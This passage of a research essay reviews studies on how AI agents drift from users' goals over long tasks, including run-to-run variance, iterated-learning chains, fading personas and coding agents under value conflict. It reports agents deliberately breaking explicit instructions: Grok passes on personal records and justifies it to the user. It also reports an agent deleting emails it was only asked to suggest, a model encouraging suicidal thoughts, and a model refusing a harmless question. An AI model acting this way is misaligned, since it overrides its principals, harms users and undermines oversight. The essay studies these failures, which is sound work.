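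Over several tasks, variance's share of the error also depends on whether the agent fails the same tests each time. An agent that always passes half of its tests and always fails the other half has no variance. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same average score, but variance makes up half of its error.

On all the tasks, variance's share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same task. They split each coding task's runs at the median number of actions. The two groups had similar average scores, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs. The same happened with longer reasoning on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

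Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because each action changes files or the outside world.

In their summary of the study, the researchers call the effect of length their most robust finding. Some critics accept the finding but dispute its interpretation. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if nearly all of those errors are variance, and that a broken model counts as coherent if it always gives the same answer. This is a fair criticism of the word "incoherent", but the measure can still be used for the narrower purpose of assessing how similar a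 model's errors are from run to run.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so longer attempts could differ more because of the question rather than the model. In coding tasks, the variation could also cause the length, since an agent that happens to choose an unusual approach may need more steps to carry it out.

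### Early choices and random steps

Variation between runs doesn't necessarily mean that agents wander, because all the variation could come from one random choice at the start.

Suppose the agent chooses infinite scroll in 70 of 100 runs and numbered pages in the other 30, and always keeps to its choice. The final results vary a lot between runs, but nothing random happens after the first step. In the equation, $d_0$ varies from run to run, $k = 1$, and both $b$ and $s$ are zero. The runs could vary just as much at the end if they all started correctly and then took a random walk.

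SWE-bench scores can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the final code. They also don't show whether the failures have anything in common, because a test's bias and variance depend only on how often the agent passes it.

One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments measured runs step by step. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own. Variance's share of the error rose as the run went on, although it levelled off for the smaller models. But the researchers always used the model's most probable output, so the variation came from the 4,096 different starting points and not from random noise in the steps.

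In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers also distinguished consistency between runs from consistency within one transcript, and said the study hadn't examined the latter. A longer reply to the same post suggests that a wrong goal would also change over time within a run. The evidence doesn't show this, since an agent can choose differently in each run and still pursue each choice to the end.

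Several studies show that runs often diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding, and Devstral 2. Pairs of runs usually differed within the first 1% of their tokens. They did so even when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, because small differences in how computers do the calculations still affect the output.

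In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to change Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The experiment doesn't show that the two words decided the outcome. Runs that involve any randomness will soon differ in wording, and most such differences probably don't matter. The choice that made one run fail could have come much later.

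Tool calls are better evidence than wording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 office tasks. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two tool calls 60% of the time. Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", produced the most variation. But even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls, so the first two calls were a large part of most runs.

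Stronger models may vary less and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where its runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and most runs reached a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, made 25% of its errors on such questions. Some of these errors were correct answers worded differently from the answer key. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the runs often made the same error.

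Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a bad path. That explains why a run stays wrong, but if runs all go wrong in the same way, they must also tend to take the same wrong action early on.

### How to tell the cases apart

None of these studies tracked how far an agent's work was from the user's meaning at each step over many long runs. To do that, researchers could give an agent the same request a hundred times and save a copy of its work at fixed steps. Someone who knows what the user meant would then score how far each copy deviates and in which direction. The table shows what the scores would look like with $s = 1$ and, except for the random walk and the early misreading, $b = 0.1$.

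| Process | Average at steps 100 and 400 | Spread between runs at steps 100 and 400 | Correlation between a run's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 and 0 | 10 and 20 | 0.5 |
| Steady growth | 10 and 40 | 10 and 20 | 0.5 |
| Levelling off ($k = 0.9$) | 1 and 1 | 2.3 and 2.3 | 0 |
| Runaway growth ($k = 1.01$) | 17 and 525 | 18 and 377 | 0.93 |
| Varied early misreading, no later drift | Unchanged | 10 and 10 | 1 |

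At step 100, a random walk and an early misreading can both produce a spread of 10 across runs, so scores from that step alone can't separate them. By step 400, the spread from the random walk has doubled, while the spread from the early misreading hasn't changed. The correlation between a run's earlier and later scores also helps distinguish the patterns. It stays high after an early misreading, because each run keeps its place among the others, but soon fades when there is a strong restoring force.

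The scores would have to measure what the agent is trying to deliver, not how much work it has done. Otherwise the deviation would seem to grow just because the agent had written more code for infinite scroll. Runs that finish early would also have to stay in the averages, or the later scores would describe only the slowest runs.

Researchers could find out when the variation arises by copying a run partway through. They might take one run at step 50, start twenty copies from the same files and context, and measure how far the copies diverge. If the copies stay close together while the original hundred runs differ widely, most of the variation arose before step 50.

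*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a way to measure something similar by comparing how an agent behaves across runs that share an identical history. The measure doesn't use labels for correct behaviour, so twenty copies that all continued with infinite scroll would score well. Someone who knew what the owner wanted would still have to check whether infinite scroll was correct.

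The researchers could also restate the goal in some of the copies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that many inconsistent failures on long tasks happen because the agent loses track of information from early in the context, and that repeating this information just before a decision would prevent them. If the copies with the reminder returned to the goal and the others didn't, the agent had lost track of a goal it could still follow. If neither group returned, the reminder might have led the agent to the same misreading again. The researchers could check this by replacing "could we paginate?" with "numbered pages, with links to click" in a third group's reminder.

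## Whether the pull is toward the model's own defaults

Suppose researchers ran those tests on the meme page and found that the work nearly always drifted toward more features than the owner wanted. They still wouldn't know why it drifted that way. The cause might be the agent's own defaults, something in the owner's files, or what people kept telling the agent along the way.

The word "default" also covers three things that people often confuse. A model has usual guesses about what users want, such as that "paginate" means infinite scroll. It has working habits, such as adding a loading animation and a back-to-top button to every list it builds. It also has values, which might lead it to strip visitors' IP addresses from the server log even though the owner asked to keep them. Evidence that a model drifts toward its values is only weak evidence that it drifts toward its habits.

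### Passing a reading along a chain

The best mathematical reason to expect drift toward defaults comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners. The first learner hears some sentences, infers a language that could have produced them, and speaks it. Each later learner does the same, but hears only the learner before it. All the learners have the same prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. They update it by Bayes' rule and then pick a language at random in proportion to the updated probabilities.

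Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner ending up with a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The central step is short. Let $h$ be a language and $d$ the sentences a learner hears. If the speakers at some point in the chain already hold each language with its prior probability, the sentences they produce have the probabilities $P(d)$ that the next learners expect. Those learners then choose language $h$ with probability

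$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. It does get there, provided that learners can sometimes mistake one language for another. The first speaker's language enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every inference along the way.

The same argument applies if readings of a request take the place of languages and notes take the place of sentences. Suppose a model gives numbered pages, which the owner wants, a prior of 0.2 and infinite scroll 0.8. An agent starts with the right reading and leaves a note for a fresh copy of itself. Such notes reflect the writer's reading 90% of the time, and otherwise they look as if the writer had the other reading in mind. If the note suggests numbered pages, the new copy gives them a probability of

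$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

If the note suggests infinite scroll, the chance that the new copy adopts the right reading is 0.03. The overall chance is therefore $0.9 \times 0.69 + 0.1 \times 0.03 \approx 0.62$. That copy then writes a note for the next one, and the right reading becomes less likely again.

The table shows the probability of numbered pages as the chain goes on. In the last two columns, each copy also rereads the owner's original request. In this example, that request is nine times as likely to come from someone who wants numbered pages as from someone who wants infinite scroll.

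| Handovers | Notes 90% reliable | Notes 99% reliable | 90% notes plus the request | 90% notes plus the request, starting from infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the request, each handover with 90% notes removes about 47% of the remaining distance to the prior. In the drift equation, this is a restoring force toward the model's default, with $k = 0.53$. Better notes slow the movement but don't change where it ends.

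Rereading the request moves the chain's endpoint to 0.69, which is what a newcomer who saw only the request would believe. It also corrects a chain that began with the wrong reading, because each new copy gets another chance to notice what the owner wrote. But rereading helps only as much as the wording distinguishes the two kinds of owner. If both are equally likely to write "could we paginate?", rereading it adds nothing and the chain goes back to 0.2.

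The result also depends on learners choosing hypotheses at random, in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Griffiths and Kalish examined what happens if each learner adopts the likeliest hypothesis instead. If notes are right 90% of the time, each copy would then believe its note, and the chain would settle at 50% for numbered pages, well above the prior. But if half of the notes fit both readings equally well, copies that receive those notes choose infinite scroll, and numbered pages fall to 8%. If the prior for numbered pages were below 10%, even a note in favour of them wouldn't outweigh it, and every copy would choose infinite scroll from the first handover on. So the chain can either weaken a model's default or exaggerate it. It isn't clear which version describes language models better, because they usually sample their words at random but can still arrive at their likeliest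 reading nearly every time.

### Which agents work like a chain

An agent resembles the chain without the request when a summary replaces everything in its context, when a new session relies on documentation from an earlier one, or when a managing agent briefs a team that never sees the user's request. It resembles the chain with the request when the software keeps the user's words next to each new summary.

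An agent working in one growing context differs from both chains because its prior affects the first reading, and after that its own record accumulates. This is how the agent that counted its own steps as evidence moved away from its prior. The mathematics therefore suggests that a reading, right or wrong, tends to persist while the context grows, and to drift toward the default when a fresh copy takes over from notes.

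How fast the work drifts toward the model's defaults depends on what a fresh copy of the model has to work from. A working component for numbered pages on the meme page is far harder to misread than a sentence in a summary. Details recorded only in prose, such as the reason for a choice or a wish to keep the page simple, should drift sooner.

### Chains of language models

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used such chains to find out what GPT-4 assumed. In one, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that answer and asked again about a man of the new age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. The answers settled into a stable pattern after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the question.

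In another set of chains, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many of the next hundred would be heads. The chains started from coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but most ended near 0% or 100%. People in similar experiments show the same tendency. It would not have been visible in any single answer, because ten flips are strong evidence and GPT-4 mostly follows them.

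Treating these end points as GPT-4's prior assumes that GPT-4 reasons roughly by Bayes' rule. Zhu and Griffiths tested this assumption with questions about cause and effect. The prior they had recovered predicted GPT-4's fresh answers slightly better than assuming no preference did on three of four measures, and slightly worse on the fourth. The theory also fits these chains better than it would fit an agent's work, because a program generated each round's data with known probabilities.

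In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues tested six models that are all old now, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain began with one of 20 texts written by people. The model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. It then passed only the result to a fresh copy of itself, and this continued for 50 steps.

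Rude or hostile language soon disappeared almost completely. Whether other properties increased or decreased depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. The result of one step often didn't predict the result of a longer chain. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

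Perez and colleagues also found stronger attraction under looser instructions. Their measure of strength is high when the final text no longer depends on the original. Random drift could also cause that, so high strength alone isn't evidence of a default. The differences in where the models ended up are better evidence. Still, it makes sense that "rephrase this" preserves more of the original than "continue this", and "numbered pages, twenty memes each" would probably survive more handovers than "make the list nicer".

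Retraining a model on its own output also forms a chain, but across versions of the model rather than within a task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B this way for ten generations. The regular correspondence between sentence structure and meaning first increased, then fell well below its peak. It lasted only when another model selected the texts that worked best for tasks such as answering questions. Keeping a random 70% of the texts didn't preserve it. As with the meme page, something outside the chain had to supply the information the chain was losing.

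### Assigned characters that fade

A model can also move toward its default while its instructions are still in its context. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat, and kept them talking for over 100 rounds. The models were from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron families, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The character's description stayed in the system prompt throughout, and even the longest conversations fitted easily into the models' contexts.

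The researchers inserted the same test questions at ten points in each conversation. Because the questions didn't change, any change in the answers had to come from the conversation before them. The models' portrayal of the characters got steadily worse. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward the traits the same model shows with no character assigned.

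That alone wouldn't prove a return to the default, since a long conversation could have pushed both versions toward a new common style. But before any conversation took place, the researchers had also listed the word patterns that distinguished the two versions. Over the rounds, the character's patterns became rarer and the ordinary assistant's became more common. By the end, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%.

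The change affected values as well as style. When someone asked Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, how to stage a massacre for a TV show, it at first gave advice in character. After 102 rounds it refused, even though the question is harmless. The characters also refused dangerous questions more often over time, approaching the ordinary assistant's refusal rate.

Models slipped out of character faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when users interviewed the character about its life. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest slipped. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to a character is an instruction about how to work. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is meant to ask questions rather than give answers but might gradually start explaining everything. Each answer would be correct, but the student would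 no longer be taught the way the teacher intended.

### Conversations that lead away from the default

The opposite also happens. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the character that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play by default, the helpful AI assistant. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside it as it writes, while it played hundreds of roles and again while it played its default character. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the assistant axis. The position of a model's activations along this axis shows how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

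Other models then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind of topic. The models drifted only slightly during coding and writing tasks and stayed within the range of the assistant. All three moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from its default, which would have been safer, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

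The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Requests for a specific piece of work kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that models reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. This evidence is indirect, because a late message also reflects the conversation before it.

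This may partly explain what happened to the fictional characters. Requests for recipes and travel plans keep a model near its usual assistant character, so a long series of them would also pull a model playing a vampire toward that character. The requests can't be the whole cause, because the test questions were the same each time and the answers still changed. A coding agent mostly gets practical requests like these and mostly reads code, so it should stay near its usual character more reliably than a chatbot that people confide in.

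Lu and colleagues also built an artificial restoring force, which pushed a model's activations back to a typical value whenever they moved too far from the assistant end of the axis. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. It would not help the owner of the meme page, because an agent can build infinite scroll while still behaving like a typical assistant.

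### Moved by what it reads

Material in the context can also change a model's opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a discussion or some reading. For some questions about safety and moral dilemmas, another model argued with them or tried to persuade them for ten rounds. For political questions, the models read long texts by conservative or progressive authors, or did their own research on such authors. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

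| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Assigned reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

These figures probably include some answers that would have changed anyway if the researchers had only repeated the question, but GPT-5 changed its position so often under persuasion that chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also gave the models tools and let them choose between options that implied different views, and 43.3% of GPT-5's choices changed after persuasion. Its stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while its choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

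An agent's work is closer to research than to debate, and research changed stated positions least. But GPT-5's results show why we shouldn't rely on this. Its research changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices of tools, so asking the agent whether it had changed its mind would have missed most of the effect.

A model can be argued out of a default, and it can also drift back to its defaults while playing a character. Both could happen if the model treats its context as evidence. Ten rounds of argument for one side are a lot of evidence and can outweigh a default. A hundred recipe requests contain no evidence that the user still wants the model to play a vampire, so it gradually returns to its default. The effect would then depend on whether the accumulated text supports what the user asked for, opposes it, or is unrelated to it.

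### When two models talk

If nobody else adds text, a model's context fills up with text written by models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1.

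When copies of the same model talked to each other, the conversations started out similar across models, but each model's conversations gradually moved toward its own typical style. Claude Haiku increasingly discussed the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 out of 1 on this trait, compared with 0.12 for the next model mentioned. Grok disagreed the most. The pattern persisted when the researchers repeated the runs and when they removed the instruction to argue for one side.

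The researchers also cite a separation score above 1 for every model as evidence that the models' end points form distinct groups. But the score can't fall below 1, even when two groups overlap completely, because the distance it uses already includes the spread within each group. The paths of the conversations and the differences in traits support the claim better.

When two different models were paired, they moved partway toward each other, and the distance between their end points shrank by 24% on average. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does when paired with a copy of itself and 1 means it ended where its partner does, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. So a partner can pull a model away from its default, but some models are much easier to move than others.

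Opinions didn't follow the same pattern as style. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support for the topics, with Grok more in favour and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, but they didn't become steadily more extreme. This fits with opinions levelling off at a point that depends on the model. It doesn't show that a team of agents would settle on a particular reading of a request, because the debates had no task to get right and the main measure was text similarity.

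### Coding agents and their values

Saebo and colleagues came closest to testing the pull of defaults on agents at work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), they gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 small software projects in OpenCode. Each project included a file of standing instructions, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt. Each run consisted of 12 requests to write part of the software, in random order, and each condition had ten runs.

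Two values conflicted in each project, and the researchers wrote instructions for both sides. In an analytics project, the agent had to pass on customers' records either in full, which a data agreement allowed, or only in anonymous form. In a login system, it had to either write test passwords into the code or keep them out. In a payment service, it had to either rely on an earlier identity check to save time or check again before every sensitive operation.

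In half of the experiments, the researchers also put comments opposing the instruction in the code. Some were above individual functions. Before each request, the researchers added another at the top of the file, such as a friendly tip from a colleague or a notice that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. After each request, a program checked whether the new code followed the instruction.

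GPT-5 mini drifted the most. Without comments, it always passed on full records as instructed, but with comments in favour of privacy, it almost always anonymised them. In the payment service, comments about security led it to break the instruction increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. It also left out the test passwords more and more often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke instructions when there were no comments. With comments, it also moved toward privacy in the analytics project and toward security in the login system, but it kept to its instructions in the payment service. When the researchers reversed the instructions and the comments, so that the comments argued against privacy or security, both models almost always followed their instructions.

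Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse in the analytics project. It had instructions to make records anonymous, and there were complaints in the comments that this made the data less useful. It passed on full records, with names, email addresses and phone numbers, and told the user this was to preserve data for machine learning. A second model checked this project for deliberate violations and found them only in this condition. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok may have had less safety training. If so, it could still have been moving toward its own default, which would be a different one.

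### What the comments did

Over 12 requests without comments, the models showed little sign of deliberately moving toward privacy or security. They moved in response to comments, and their values seem to have determined which comments had an effect. This is a weaker default than the one in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, where the prior comes to dominate without outside pressure.

Violations became more frequent during many of the runs with comments. But each request brought a new comment, so by the end the agents had seen more arguments as well as done more work. An experiment that spread the same number of comments over more requests could separate the two effects. The comments also may not have been equally persuasive in both directions. A notice about a breach of the law is a better reason to depart from an instruction than a complaint about accuracy, whatever the model's values are.

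In some of these tests, an agent that forgets an instruction can look like one acting on its values. The program counted a violation in the login system whenever the required password was missing. An agent might leave the password out because it objected to passwords in code or because it had lost track of an unusual instruction. GPT-5 mini and Grok left out more passwords over time even without comments, and the model used to judge those omissions didn't classify them as deliberate. The analytics project is a cleaner test because the agent had to write either "true" or "false" for anonymous records every time, so it couldn't favor privacy just by leaving something out.

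None of this was a misreading, since the instructions were explicit and the agents that deliberately broke them understood them. The owner of a project with such comments would at least see the agent's reasons in the code. If a value influenced how an agent interpreted an ambiguous request, the result would be harder to notice, but the study didn't test that.

### Which defaults does the evidence support?

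The evidence for a pull toward the model's own defaults is strongest for values, at least for privacy and security in two of the three coding models. Those experiments had agents write code over several requests and compared drift in both directions. Models that played villains also became more cautious again as the character faded, and agents whose summaries had dropped a rule fell back on their trained behaviour. However, Saebo and colleagues tested small projects with somewhat artificial rules, and they note that the result may not extend to choices such as whether to favour readable or fast code.

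There is good evidence that models make common guesses and that a chain of fresh copies can drift toward them, but hardly any of it comes from agents on long tasks. A guess mostly affects how the agent first reads the request, and a bias at that point isn't drift. The agent would move toward the guess later only if it lost the user's words or started to doubt its first reading. The summary that turned "suggest emails to delete" into deleting them might be an example, because people more often want an inbox cleared than a list of candidates, but a single summary could just as well have gone wrong by chance.

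The evidence is thinnest for working habits, which are probably what many users have in mind when they complain that agents overdo things. In the telephone game, some models lengthened texts and others shortened them, and Yang and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o formatted replies differently. Neither study tested agents building software. Some of the pushback in the 20,574 coding sessions was about agents doing more than the developer had asked, but this could come from either a habit of over-building or a vague request.

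Defaults account for only 2.44% of the causes that Tang and colleagues assigned to the episodes of pushback in those sessions, which counts against defaults causing most visible failures. But this figure is a poor estimate of how much defaults matter, because the cause of many episodes remained undetermined and a default is rarely identifiable from a single log. A developer's complaint about an unwanted button shows that the agent added it, but not that the agent adds one to every page. Detecting that pattern would require comparing many runs on different projects. Developers also have no reason to complain about defaults that suit them.

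To test whether models drift toward their own habits, researchers could first give several models loosely worded jobs and record what each tends to add. They would then give the same models long jobs with a plain limit, such as "numbered pages and nothing else", and count the additions at each stage. If habits cause the drift, each model should move toward its own usual additions and not just toward more code. Halfway through some of the runs, another model could take over with all the files and context. If the additions then changed to those typical of the new model, they would be coming from the model. If they continued as before, the record left by the first model would be the more likely cause.
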